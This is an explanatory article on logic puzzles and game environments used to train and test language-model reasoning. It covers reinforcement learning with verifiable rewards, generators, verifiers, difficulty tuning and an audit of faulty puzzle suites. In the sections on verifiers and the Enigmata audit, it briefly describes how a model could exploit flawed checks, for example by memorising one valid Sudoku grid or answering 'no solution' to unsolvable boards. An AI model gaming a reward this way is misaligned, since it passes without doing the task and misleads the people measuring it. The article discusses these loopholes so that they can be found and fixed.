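# Logic puzzles and games for testing and training language-model reasoning, and what mathematics and code leave out

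## What are puzzle and game environments, and why are they used?

A puzzle or game environment is a computer program that sets a language model a task and scores the result. One might give the model a half-empty Sudoku grid and check its solution. Another might run a board game, pass each position to the model as text, and report who won. Researchers use these environments to compare models and to train them, using the scores as feedback. The practice spread quickly after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to reason at length from automatic scores alone. Most of the open research that followed took its problems from mathematics and programming. Researchers added puzzles and games as a further source of problems, claiming that a program can check them easily and reliably and that they require kinds of reasoning that mathematics and code miss.

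### The basic terms

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. On a Sudoku, it might use that chain to try a 7 in a corner, find a clash two rows down, and go back to try a 4.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are sets of problems, traditionally fixed lists, with a scoring rule. An environment can also be used to compare models, but it usually has two programs instead of a fixed list. The generator creates instances, which are concrete problems such as a single Sudoku grid, and has settings that control their size and difficulty. The verifier checks whether the model's answer is correct. In *Enigmata* (2025), a suite of 36 puzzle tasks from ByteDance and several Chinese universities, the generator for the grid puzzle Binario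 has two such settings, grid size and the number of blank cells.

A rollout is one complete attempt at an instance. It can be a single response to a Sudoku, including the chain of thought, or a whole game from the first move to the last. A model's pass rate on an instance is the share of its rollouts that succeed.

The research group Epoch AI defines automatic grading more broadly, to include using a second language model to mark answers against a rubric. Puzzle environments mostly use verifiers that apply fixed rules instead, so the same answer always gets the same score.

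### How a score trains a model

The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. An older practice, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scored responses with a reward model, a second network that had learned to predict which responses people prefer. Tulu's developers kept the training objective and swapped the reward model for a function that checks the answer. The procedure is a loop:

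1. Draw a problem from a stock, or have a generator write a new one.
2. Sample several attempts from the model. Its choice of words is partly random, so the attempts differ.
3. Score every attempt with the verifier.
4. Adjust the model's weights so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less so. Then start again with the altered model.

DeepSeek's researchers set out their version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At each step they drew 32 questions and sampled 16 attempts at each. An attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for keeping to the required format. They then weighed each attempt against the others in its group, with a quantity called the advantage:

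$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts in the group (here 16), and std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage raises the probability of that attempt and a negative one lowers it. Suppose, ignoring the format reward, that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only 1 of the 16 is correct, its advantage is about 3.87, so a rare success moves the model more than a common one. Two further terms restrain the update. One limits how much a single step can change an attempt's probability, and the other penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

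When all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the group. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for the journal Nature, made this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. The same is true when all 16 succeed. The useful problems are therefore those the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and these change as it improves. With a generator that has a difficulty setting, researchers can keep producing useful problems.

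The reward also doesn't identify which parts of a chain of thought contributed to a correct answer. As Kambhampati pointed out, every token that led up to the answer gets credit, including tangents and dead ends. This is a reason for caution about reading the chain as a record of how the model reached its answer.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that learned from this loop without worked examples, still improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. Training took 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or more than five million attempts in total. That is far more than people could have marked by hand, so the method depends on an automatic check that takes little compute.

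### Why mathematics and code came first

A verifier for a mathematics problem can be very simple. DeepSeek's model put its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with a reference answer. For programming problems, a program ran the model's code against test cases. According to *SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), open attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results concentrated on these two subjects mainly because such pass-or-fail rules are easy to design. Both subjects also already had large stocks of exam and competition problems.

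Even in mathematics and code, answers are not always easy to check. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its reinforcement learning data because their correctness is difficult to determine, so in mathematics the model practised reaching a number or an expression. Checking code also took some work, because the contest sites from which DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming problems do not publish their original tests. The company had another model write programs that generate candidate tests, used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and kept the tests that exposed faults in incorrect submissions.

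Getting enough training problems is also difficult. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Gym*, argue that the problems come either from human experts, which is expensive, or from the web, which is neither reliable nor sustainable. When the set of problems is fixed, test problems or their answers can also end up in a model's training data (contamination), and a high score may then reflect memory. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, object that the problems in popular mathematics sets vary in difficulty in ways the experimenter does not control, which makes it hard to study how training affects a model.

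A puzzle generator deals with both problems because it can produce new instances throughout training and lets the experimenter set their difficulty. Puzzles are also useful for testing because most need no specialist knowledge, so a model's failure is less likely to be due to a missing fact.

### Four kinds of environment

Environments differ in what the model must return and how much it knows at the start. Most fall into four kinds.

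Sudoku is the standard example of a puzzle that the model answers once. The prompt contains the rules and the whole starting grid, and the model reasons and then writes out the finished grid. The verifier can check that every row, column and box holds each digit once and that the starting digits are unchanged.

The eight puzzle is a sliding-tile puzzle with eight numbered tiles and one gap in a three-by-three frame. The answer is a sequence of moves that slides the tiles into order. Many sequences may work, so a sound verifier carries out the proposed moves and checks where the tiles end up. Researchers set puzzles of this kind in two ways, which test somewhat different things. In *Enigmata*, the model writes the whole sequence in one response. In the environments of *LUMINA* (2026), it takes one action at a time, gets a brief reply such as "move successful", and must finish within a turn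 limit based on the fewest actions needed. Writing a full plan lets the model revise it before committing, but the model has to keep track of every intermediate position itself. When it acts step by step, it finds out whether a move was legal only after using a turn.

Some environments hide the rules. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses Frozen Lake, a small grid game in which the player walks to a goal while avoiding holes in the ice, but removes the explanation of the rules from the prompt. The model still learns from the prompt that the letter P marks its position, that it should reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and that it can move up, down, left or right. It has to discover the rest by moving around. A good score therefore depends on how the model gathers and interprets new information, which Sudoku doesn't test because the whole problem is on the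 page.

The remaining kind of environment includes another player. In tic-tac-toe, the model's next position depends on its opponent's move, and the score is a win, draw or loss at the end. The opponent can be a simple program, a different model, or a copy of the model in training, which researchers call self-play. A reward that comes only at the end makes training harder, because one number is the only feedback on thousands of earlier tokens. *Stratagem* (2026), a method for training through self-play, reduces the problem by treating each complete response as one action, instead of the usual approach of treating every token as an action.

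You can't tell from a game's name which kind of environment it is. *SAT-RL* (2026) lists 40 tic-tac-toe problems and 20 chess problems that require checkmate in one move in the Enigmata test set. In both types, the model responds once and no opponent moves in reply.

### A short history

AI researchers were using games well before they turned to language models. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trace this history from a 2013 collection of Atari games, which helped to establish modern reinforcement learning, to landmark systems for Go in 2017 and StarCraft II in 2019. Research on language models began with fixed sets of written questions. BIG-Bench Hard, from 2022, has 23 tasks; KOR-Bench and ZebraLogic followed in 2024, and a harder successor to BIG-Bench Hard in 2025. These four benchmarks were designed to test models. According to a comparison by Liu and colleagues,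 none came with training data, and only ZebraLogic had adjustable difficulty.

Training models on individual puzzles became popular within weeks of DeepSeek's release. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, built TinyZero, a small model that learned Countdown, the television number game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* put the group's costs at under $30.

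In February 2025, Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, small by the standards of the time, on fewer than 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but then his statement would be true, which is impossible for a knave. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. After training, the model's average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters rose from 19% to 89%. On puzzles with eight characters, one more than any in the training data, it rose from 1% to 67%.

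Three much broader suites appeared in May 2025: SynLogic with 35 tasks, Enigmata with 36, and Reasoning Gym with over 100. Not every puzzle in these suites is newly generated. Enigmata has generators for 30 of its tasks, and the other six draw on fixed pools of problems. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) later adapted 94 tasks so that a program can generate parallel versions of the same problem in 14 languages.

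In all three 2025 suites, the model gives a single response. During 2026, researchers turned to environments in which the model acts over many turns. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) applied self-play to conversation, with a reward that depends on how the conversation turns out. GlyphBench, released in September, has over 360 tasks from nine families of games. Each scene is a grid of text symbols with a legend, and the model replies with a named action. For the 303 standard tasks, Creus Castanyer and colleagues capped each episode at 512 turns and kept its total reward between −1 and 1, which makes it easier to mix different games in one training run. The other 59 tasks, some of them in the dungeon game NetHack, allow longer play.

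Researchers still use fixed puzzle sets, partly because programs cannot generate every kind of puzzle. Stojanovski and colleagues concede that generators struggle with tasks that need creativity or wide knowledge. In *Puzzling-Bench*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 23,777 human-written puzzles from an online forum, including riddles, ciphers and wordplay. The best model they tested, GPT-6.1, solved 74.8% of a 255-puzzle set. To check for contamination, they also set aside 254 puzzles that appeared after the training cutoffs of six of the nine models they tested.

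### The two claims

The first claim, that checking takes little effort and is reliable, has two parts. The part about effort is easier to accept, at least once the software exists, because a verifier can then mark an answer without human judgment. Stojanovski and colleagues require this of every task in their library. Writing the software is harder, and Liu and colleagues name the need for separate rules for each task as the main challenge of this kind of data.

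Puzzle verifiers are not always reliable. Xie and colleagues called their reward rules "nearly unhackable" only after repairing them repeatedly. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) had to correct Enigmata before reusing it. For Light Up, a grid puzzle, and for a navigation task, the verifier accepted only one stored solution although others were valid. The researchers dropped the crosswords because a program had assembled them from a pool of clues and filled gaps with made-up letters. When a test rejects correct answers, a model looks weaker than it is. The same fault does more harm in training because it pushes the model away from correct answers.

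The second claim is about coverage. Liu and colleagues argue that the focus on mathematics and code left methods for general reasoning underexplored, and *Enigmata* reports that the leading reasoning models of early 2025 still struggled with puzzles that people solve without special knowledge. As a description of training data, "mathematics and code" fits the open reproductions of *DeepSeek-R1* better than *DeepSeek-R1* itself. Its reinforcement learning data already included 15,000 logic questions, alongside 26,000 mathematics questions and 25,000 programming problems. Among the logic questions were zebra puzzles (working out from a list of clues who owns what) and the 24 game (making 24 out of given numbers).

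The contents of the training data do not settle whether training on puzzles is useful, because that also depends on whether skills transfer between tasks. The claim that mathematics and code leave gaps is mostly about planning, constraint satisfaction (finding values for a set of variables that break none of the stated rules) and scientific inference (working out a hidden rule by observing, choosing tests and revising hypotheses). If skill in mathematics and code carries over to all of these, there is no gap worth filling, however narrow the data. Even if the gap is real, puzzles may not fill it. A model could become excellent at Sudoku and sliding-tile puzzles without getting any better at drawing up a hospital rota or choosing the next experiment.

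## How does a program write a puzzle and check the answer?

For a small logic puzzle, the generator and the verifier can use the same few lines of code. A large suite takes more work, mostly to keep the problems solvable and at a useful level of difficulty. Researchers now have language models do part of this work.

### One puzzle from start to finish

In another knights-and-knaves puzzle, A says "B is a knave" and B says "A and I are the same kind". Each is a knight or a knave, so there are four possible assignments. An assignment works only if every knight's statement is true and every knave's is false.

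| A | B | "B is a knave" (said by A) | "A and I are the same kind" (said by B) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knight | knight | false, but a knight said it | true, as it should be | fails |
| knight | knave | true, as it should be | false, as it should be | survives |
| knave | knight | false, as it should be | false, but a knight said it | fails |
| knave | knave | true, but a knave said it | true, but a knave said it | fails |

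So A is a knight and B is a knave.

A generator can write puzzles like this by choosing statements at random and running the test on all four assignments. If exactly one passes, it keeps the puzzle. If it had chosen "A is a knave" for B, each character would be accusing the other, and two assignments would pass, one with A as the knight and one with B as the knight. If it had chosen "I am a knave" for A, no assignment would pass, because the statement would be false from a knight and true from a knave. The generator would discard either puzzle and try again.

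The verifier runs the same test once, on the assignment in the model's response. First it has to find that assignment in the text, so the prompt specifies a format for the answer. This step can affect a model's score. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) raised one model's score on BIG-Bench Hard from the published 62.7% to 70.4% by asking for the answer between tags, showing an example, and accepting more ways of stating the answer.

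### Two ways to verify an answer

The generator has already found the answer when it accepts the puzzle, so it can store "A knight, B knave" for the verifier to compare with the model's response. The verifier can also work without a stored answer by testing the response against the rules, as in the table. The two methods always agree if the puzzle has one solution.

They give different results when a puzzle has several solutions. *AutoLogi* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes a puzzle about a race between seven runners, S, T, U, W, X, Y and Z, each dressed in red or green. No two consecutive finishers both wear red. Y finishes before T and W, and exactly two of the runners ahead of Y wear red. S comes sixth, and Z finishes before U. The model may give any finishing order and colors that meet these conditions.

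The two red runners ahead of Y can't finish next to each other, so Y finishes fourth or later. T and W both finish behind Y and S is sixth, so Y finishes fourth or earlier. Y is therefore fourth, which leaves six finishing orders, each with five ways to assign the colours. That makes 30 correct answers among 645,120 possible arrangements. A verifier that compared responses with one stored arrangement would reject the other 29. *Enigmata* had this kind of fault in Light Up.

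Checking an answer against the rules instead of a stored solution also makes the generator simpler. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), a training method with 400 environments, generates Sudokus by blanking out some cells in a random complete grid, so each puzzle has at least one solution. A puzzle may have others, but the verifier accepts any grid that satisfies the constraints. If it compared answers with a stored solution, the generator would also have to make sure there was no other solution.

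The risk with this method is an incomplete set of rules. A Sudoku verifier that didn't check the starting digits would accept any valid grid, and a model could earn full marks every time by memorising one.

### Why checking is often cheaper than solving

Two characters give four possible assignments, and each extra character doubles the number. Ten characters give 1,024, and thirty give more than a billion. A good solver won't try them all, because one contradiction can rule out many at once, but it still has to search. To check a proposed answer for thirty characters, the verifier evaluates each of the thirty statements once.

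Zeng and colleagues use this imbalance in several environments. In one, the model is given a set of points joined by one-way links and must find a route that visits every point exactly once. A program can easily check a proposed route, but finding one is an NP-complete problem, which means that no known method solves every large instance quickly. In another environment, a program generates a function and differentiates it, and the model must recover the original from the derivative. Differentiation follows fixed rules, but integration can take ingenuity, and the verifier never has to do it. An environment can therefore, in principle, train a model on problems that its designers could not solve.

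The imbalance can disappear when the question asks for the best answer. He and colleagues give this grid as an example. The task is to get from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down, at the lowest total cost:

```
2 7 3 1
5 1 8 4
3 6 2 9
1 4 7 2
```

Always stepping to the smaller neighbour gives a total of 25. The best route goes down the left side and along the bottom, and its total is 24. Anyone can check that this route is legal and adds up to 24, but the verifier has to solve the puzzle to confirm that no route has a lower total. It works out the lowest total for reaching each square in turn.

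The verifier has an advantage here because it can run a program, while the model has to reason in text. Zeng and colleagues therefore don't let the model run code in their environments. They compare this to teaching a pupil to multiply by hand even though a calculator is faster and more reliable. The model is meant to practise reasoning, since a program could produce the answer anyway.

### Building a suite of puzzles

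A suite needs this machinery for every task. Liu and colleagues built SynLogic's 35 tasks in six steps:

1. They chose tasks that need several steps of reasoning, from well-known puzzles such as Sudoku and from existing benchmarks.
2. For each task, they identified the settings that control difficulty, such as the size of a Sudoku grid.
3. They wrote a generator by hand, with automatic checks that each instance was correct and solvable.
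4. They set limits on difficulty by testing existing models. The upper limit was the hardest setting at which DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini, two strong reasoning models of the time, solved an instance at least once in ten attempts. The lower limit was the easiest setting at which ordinary chat models had a pass rate between zero and one half.
5. They turned each instance into a prompt with a template written for the task.
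6. They wrote a verifier for each task.

Most of this was manual. Liu and colleagues generated the data for 33 of the tasks themselves, partly because hardly any of the benchmarks they borrowed from had released a generator. For the other two, zebra puzzles and the ARC-AGI pattern puzzles, they used existing data. The fourth step also makes the suite depend on the models they tried in 2025. A setting too hard for all of those models fell outside the range, although it might be right for a stronger model today.

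Small slips in wording at the fifth step can make a task ambiguous. A sample shortest-path problem from Reasoning Gym includes an instruction to give a list of directions, followed by an instruction to give the length of the path, though the stored answer is the list.

Stojanovski and colleagues designed Reasoning Gym around three principles. A program must be able to mark every task without human judgment. Tasks should have a large space of possible answers, so that a general strategy works better than memorising or exploiting loopholes. Each generator should also have settings that control difficulty. The generators have other settings for a problem's structure, such as the types of constraint, and for its presentation, such as names and number formats. For example, one instance of the knights-and-knaves task calls the characters sages and fools.

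Not every task meets the second principle. By default, that same task has two characters and four possible answers, so a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. The hard setting has three characters, so a blind guess is still right one time in eight. In training, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound deduction.

### Reasoning Gym's scores in 2025

Stojanovski and colleagues tested models on Reasoning Gym without training them on it first. Among reasoning models, o3-mini scored 63.5% overall, DeepSeek-R1 59.5% and Grok 3 Mini 55.1%. Among models not trained for reasoning, Llama 4 Maverick scored 41.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40.3% and Gemma 3 27B 20.3%. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these.

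Models scored relatively high in algebra, arithmetic and geometry, which Stojanovski and colleagues attribute to the emphasis on mathematics in recent training. They scored lower on algorithmic tasks, and lower still on games and "cognition", a category that includes recognising patterns and rotating a cube. Even the strongest models scored below 50% in these last two categories. Many of their tasks describe a visual scene in text, so a low score could reflect trouble with the format as much as with the reasoning.

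The researchers also compared easy and hard settings for each task. These were the largest falls for o3-mini, with the corresponding figures for DeepSeek-R1:

| Category | Tasks in category | Fall for o3-mini | Fall for DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2 | 71.9% | 61.8% |
| Graphs | 6 | 33.8% | 29.6% |
| Geometry | 4 | 33.1% | 11.8% |
| Algorithms | 32 | 25.6% | 27.9% |

Stojanovski and colleagues concluded that the models' skills were shallow, and that the models may have been applying solution templates instead of robust strategies. The falls are real, but this is only one of several explanations. The steepest fall comes from a category with just two tasks, and many hard settings make the problem much longer without changing the method. In one task, the model lists the numbers in a square table in spiral order. The easy tables are at most 10 by 10 and the hard ones go up to 50 by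 50, so the longest list grows from 100 numbers to 2,500. A model that used the same strategy on both and got each number right 99.9% of the time, independently, would produce a perfect list for about 90% of the 10-by-10 tables and about 8% of the 50-by-50 ones.

Some of the hard settings aren't harder than the easy ones. A full-size Sudoku has 30 to 50 blanks on both the easy and hard settings. The four-by-four version has 8 to 12 blanks on the easy setting and 6 to 10 on the hard one.

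Designers can catch such mistakes by measuring pass rates at each level. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *TRON* for a suite of 520 environments that present puzzles as images. They ran a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on four of the suite's ten difficulty levels. Its average pass rate fell from 72.8% at the lowest level to 59.9%, 48.0% and 41.3% at the three higher ones. They also checked whether each verifier accepted the correct answer and rejected a wrong one, and whether different environments produced near-identical problems. They then rewrote 18 environments that fell short on quality.

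### Fitting the difficulty to the learner

A training puzzle has to be difficult for the particular model being trained. Training compares the model's attempts at the same puzzle with one another, so a puzzle is useful only if some attempts do better than others.

If the model's pass rate on a puzzle is $p$ and its $n$ attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one success and at least one failure is

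$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

| Pass rate | Chance of mixed results, 8 attempts | Chance of mixed results, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 57% | 81% |
| 99% | 8% | 15% |

At a pass rate of 1%, the trainer needs an average of about 13 groups of eight attempts to get one with both passes and failures, which the model can learn from. Some training methods leave the other groups out of the update and keep sampling until the batch is full, but generating the discarded groups still takes compute.

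Liu and colleagues therefore made two versions of their data, with about 33,000 harder instances for a 32-billion-parameter model and 16,000 easier ones for a 7-billion-parameter model. On eight tasks, the smaller model's training accuracy was still zero after reinforcement learning, even at the easier settings, so they dropped those tasks from its version.

Problems of fixed difficulty become too easy as a model improves, so Zeng and colleagues adjust the difficulty during training, separately for each environment. Every environment starts at level 0, and the program tracks the model's accuracy at the highest level reached so far. Once the model has made enough attempts at that level and its accuracy is at least 90%, the program opens the next level. New problems come from a sliding window of recent levels, so the easiest ones eventually drop out. The 90% threshold leaves some margin because,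 at that pass rate, 57% of groups of eight attempts would still have mixed results.

Zeng and colleagues tested the idea by training a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting lists and, separately, on multiplying numbers. When they fixed the difficulty at levels 0 to 1, the model mastered all the problems and the share of useful groups fell to zero. With fixed ranges of 0 to 20 or 0 to 100, some groups remained useful, but far fewer than when they adjusted the difficulty. The range of 0 to 20 had an unfair advantage because it matched the range of the test problems, but the runs with adjusted difficulty still did as well or better.

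They then trained four models on 256 environments at once. After 400 steps, the highest level reached varied from 0 in some environments to 12 in others. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covered all these levels but gave worse results in every comparison. One range won't suit every puzzle, because level 5 of one can be far harder than level 5 of another.

Zeng and colleagues tested the four models on 50 environments kept out of training, and performance also improved as the number of training environments rose from 1 to 4, 16 and 256. A single generator can already supply endless instances, so the benefit must have come from the variety of tasks.

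The largest experiment used all 400 environments to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on a fixed set of about 136,000 problems. Training with the adjustable environments raised the model's average on six benchmarks of mathematics, code and logic by 3.37 percentage points in about 1,100 hours of processor time, while continuing with the old problems added 0.49 points in 3,600 hours. The two runs differed in their problems as well as in how difficulty was set, so the fixed-range experiments are better evidence for the effect of adjusting difficulty.

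### When language models write the environments

Zeng and colleagues wrote all 400 environments by hand, after finding in early trials that leading language models couldn't do it reliably. The models struggled to write unambiguous prompts, generators that produced valid and varied problems, and verifiers that could handle unexpected answers. They also often failed to design tasks where checking an answer takes less work than finding one. Other groups had language models write the code and concentrated on filtering out the failures.

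Zhu and colleagues began with multiple-choice questions from datasets of reasoning exams. A language model extracted the background and constraints of each question and rewrote it as an open puzzle, like the one about the runners. It then wrote a verifier for the constraints and a second program that ran the verifier on every possible arrangement. If no arrangement passed, either the puzzle or the code was wrong, and the model tried again. This check caught 23% of the Chinese puzzles and 11% of the English ones. To vary the difficulty, the researchers removed constraints or had the model add some. About 30% of the added constraints made the puzzle unsolvable.

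This filter only shows that a puzzle has at least one answer that the verifier accepts. A verifier that omitted a constraint would accept some wrong answers and still pass the filter. Zhu and colleagues therefore compared the verdicts of the verifiers and of GPT-4 Turbo, a language model acting as judge, with the majority vote of three people on 90 responses. The verifiers disagreed with the majority in 3 cases and GPT-4 Turbo in 17.

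For training, the researchers had a model attempt each puzzle eight times and used the verifier to separate correct responses from incorrect ones. They then trained the model to prefer the correct responses, using a method called direct preference optimisation. A 72-billion-parameter model's score rose from 31.7% to 38.7% on one of the original multiple-choice sets, and from 46.0% to 52.1% on the reasoning part of LiveBench, a separate benchmark. The LiveBench gain is less certain because the starting score came from the public leaderboard and the final one from the researchers' own runs. They also tried training a 7-billion-parameter model on the larger model's correct responses, but its LiveBench score fell slightly, from 30.7% to 30.1%.

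He and colleagues had a model invent the tasks themselves. They started from around 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" and "time scheduling", and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write eight environments for each. The same model then judged the code. To pass, an environment had to check answers without a reference answer, or set a task that is easy for a program and hard by hand. The judge also looked for unclear questions and loopholes, and sent failures back for revision. The model then attempted problems at five difficulty levels, and the researchers kept only environments where its success rate fell significantly as the level rose. This left 418 of the roughly 800 candidates. Because the same model wrote and judged the environments and attempted the problems, it may have missed the kinds of errors it tends to make.

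He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 16,000 instances from these environments. Its scores rose from 65.9% to 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, from 82.3% to 91.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 9.8% to 14.0% on the 2024 AIME. Its score on BIG-Bench Extra Hard rose from 11.2% to 14.3%, but always giving the most common answer to each task would score 13.1%. The gain on BIG-Bench Hard also calls for some caution, because many of the keywords came from a language model that had been shown one problem from each of that benchmark's tasks. This didn't add test problems to the training data, but it did bias the choice of topics towards those in the test.

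Their further experiments compared checking responses by rules with checking them against stored answers. The trained model scored 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard with verifiers written in code. It scored 74.9% when code computed a reference answer and the verifier compared the response with it, and 68.8% when the reference answers came from a language model reasoning in text. On this test, it helped to use a program rather than a language model's reasoning, but it made little difference whether that program checked the response or solved the problem. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, all three versions scored between 14.2% and 14.6%.

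They also varied the number of environments while keeping the total number of instances about the same. Four hundred environments gave 75.2%, 100 gave 69.9%, and 25 gave 71.2%. The largest set did best, in line with the results of Zeng and colleagues, but 25 environments scored higher than 100, so scores didn't rise steadily with the number of environments.

In *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use language-model agents that write, run and revise code over many steps. The agents rewrite an existing generator and verifier to make a task with new rules. The researchers call this agentic meta-synthesis because it produces new kinds of puzzle as well as new instances. Two rounds expanded the set from 400 hand-written tasks to 953.

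The filter is stricter than in the other projects. One agent reviews the wording and difficulty. Several independently written solvers then work out the answer to each instance, and the majority answer becomes the reference. Other agents see only the puzzle's text and try to solve it by writing their own code, and at least three in five must reach the same answer. This catches puzzles whose text omits information found only in the generator's code.

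In a sample of 100 attempts to create a task, 55 passed. Each accepted task cost $1.18 on average, and 88% of the money went to checking. Of 44 failures the researchers examined, 22 came from bugs in the code, 19 from unsolvable puzzles or other faults, and 3 from ambiguous wording. Rejected tasks tend to be harder, because a sound task that is too difficult for the reviewing agents looks the same as a broken one.

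The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 240 steps, once on the original tasks and once on the new ones. The model trained on the new tasks scored an average of 2.0 percentage points higher on five logic benchmarks and 3.0 points higher on five mathematics benchmarks. It also wrote longer responses, and about half of its advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of tokens used in training. For a version of the model that could already reason at length, the advantage was 1.7 points in logic and only 0.2 in mathematics.

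### Starting from a solved problem

All of these filters check whether a finished task and its verifier agree. For their image puzzles, Yang and colleagues instead determine the answer first and build the task around it. For a triangle problem, the program picks two angles, say 55° and 70°, and computes the third as 55°. It then draws the triangle with the third angle left blank. Because the program already has the answer, the verifier doesn't need to interpret the picture. Training on the suite raised the average scores of three vision-language models on outside benchmarks by 2.5 to 3.1 percentage points.

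*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same order to tasks in which the model acts over many turns. The problems come from operations research, the mathematics of decisions about stock, routes and schedules, and exact methods for solving them already exist. A program draws the numbers for a problem and solves it. A language model then uses a passage from a real document to turn the problem into a scenario with a database, instructions and at least ten tools that the player can call.

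One example is a warehouse that sells three components over six days. A truck can bring at most six units a day, and any delivery costs a fixed 37.69. Unsold stock carries forward, and unmet demand incurs a penalty. The player sees a forecast for each component, but the true demand is hidden and often differs from the forecast. The player can call a tool to see one component's true demand for all six days, but this uses a turn.

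The score compares the player's result with two reference values that the program computed before the scenario existed:

$$r = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{u - u_0}{u^* - u_0}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the player's result, $u_0$ is the result of a simple default policy, and $u^*$ is the best possible result. "Clip" means that values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. In the warehouse, the default earns 22.74 and the optimum is 45.01, so a profit of 40 scores about 0.78. This graded score distinguishes between attempts that a pass-or-fail mark would treat alike. However, a player may be unable to score 1, because the optimum assumes that the player knows the demand from the start.

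The language model can still make mistakes when it writes the scenario, so the pipeline checks that the code runs. For eight of the eleven problem types, it also plays the known best solution through the finished environment to confirm that the solution earns the expected result. A later audit of 80 environments found no failures. Shen and colleagues produced 3,300 environments at one to three cents each. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model they later trained, succeeded on 21 of 30 requests to write an environment, and the larger Qwen3.7-Max succeeded on all 30.

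Training used the group comparison described above, but without dividing by the standard deviation. A lone success in a group of 16 therefore has an advantage of 0.94 instead of 3.87, so rare successes get less extra weight. The model trained on three types of problem, and its average score across five types rose from 0.204 to 0.815.

Shen and colleagues also presented the same problems in two other forms. When the prompt contained the whole problem and asked for a written answer, the untrained model scored 0.962. When the model had all the numbers but had to act step by step, it scored 0.231. So it could already solve the mathematics, but mostly struggled to carry out a plan as the situation changed. In one task, it spent 27 of its 29 budget units in the first three of seven periods. After training, it planned across all seven and got the full score.

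The model also improved on tasks from other sources. In a simulated online shop that runs for 365 days, its average final balance over five runs rose from 54,294 to 182,844. It went bankrupt in one run before training and in none afterward. Five runs is a small sample for such a long simulation. Gains elsewhere were smaller, with scores rising from 61.3 to 64.1 on a set of tool-use tests and from 0.700 to 0.794 on a travel-planning benchmark.

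## When does the automatic score mislead?

A verifier that applies fixed rules gives the same answer the same score every time, even when that score is wrong. *Enigmata* claimed "reliable evaluation" and "strict train-eval separation", meaning that test puzzles stay out of the training data. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, a later paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, reused the puzzle suite and found problems with both. Most of the puzzles are ordinary ones with simple rules, which should be the easiest kind to check.

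### The Enigmata audit

In the fifteen puzzle, the four-by-four version of the eight puzzle, sliding moves can reach only half of all arrangements of the tiles, so a generator that shuffles them at random needs a test to discard unsolvable boards. Enigmata's generator had such a test, but it contained two sign errors. Of 6,024 boards, 3,070 were unsolvable, about the share that random shuffling would produce with no test. A model could earn about half the marks by answering "no solution" every time.

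The researchers repaired the set by starting from the finished puzzle and making moves backwards, which guarantees a solution. They also confirmed that no test board was identical to a training board or one move away from it.

Other faults penalised correct answers. In a magic square, every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. The verifier rejected any square with a negative entry, including 48.8% of the reference answers. In two tasks that ask for a route through every point, it never accepted the answer that no route exists. In Minesweeper, it compared responses with an incomplete list of mines and often rejected correct responses that listed more. In a car-painting task, the reference answer came from a method that doesn't always find the best solution, so a model's answer could be better.

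The verifiers for Countdown and the 24 game had the opposite fault and accepted operators other than the four the rules allow. The researchers counted verifier defects in 13 of the 36 puzzle families, including those in Light Up and the navigation task described earlier.

In five families, the rules in the prompt did not match the verifier. The Countdown prompt required every intermediate result to be a positive whole number, but 27.2% of the reference solutions broke this rule. The Light Up prompt left out the rule that light must reach every empty cell.

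The researchers also removed 13,664 duplicate training puzzles, and 499 puzzles about finding a rule from examples because the examples fitted more than one answer. Only 2.8% of the training crosswords had solutions made up entirely of real words. In the evaluation crosswords, 84.8% of clue-answer pairs appeared word for word in training. A crossword could therefore be new as a whole while most of its clues were familiar, and keeping whole puzzles separate does little good in that case.

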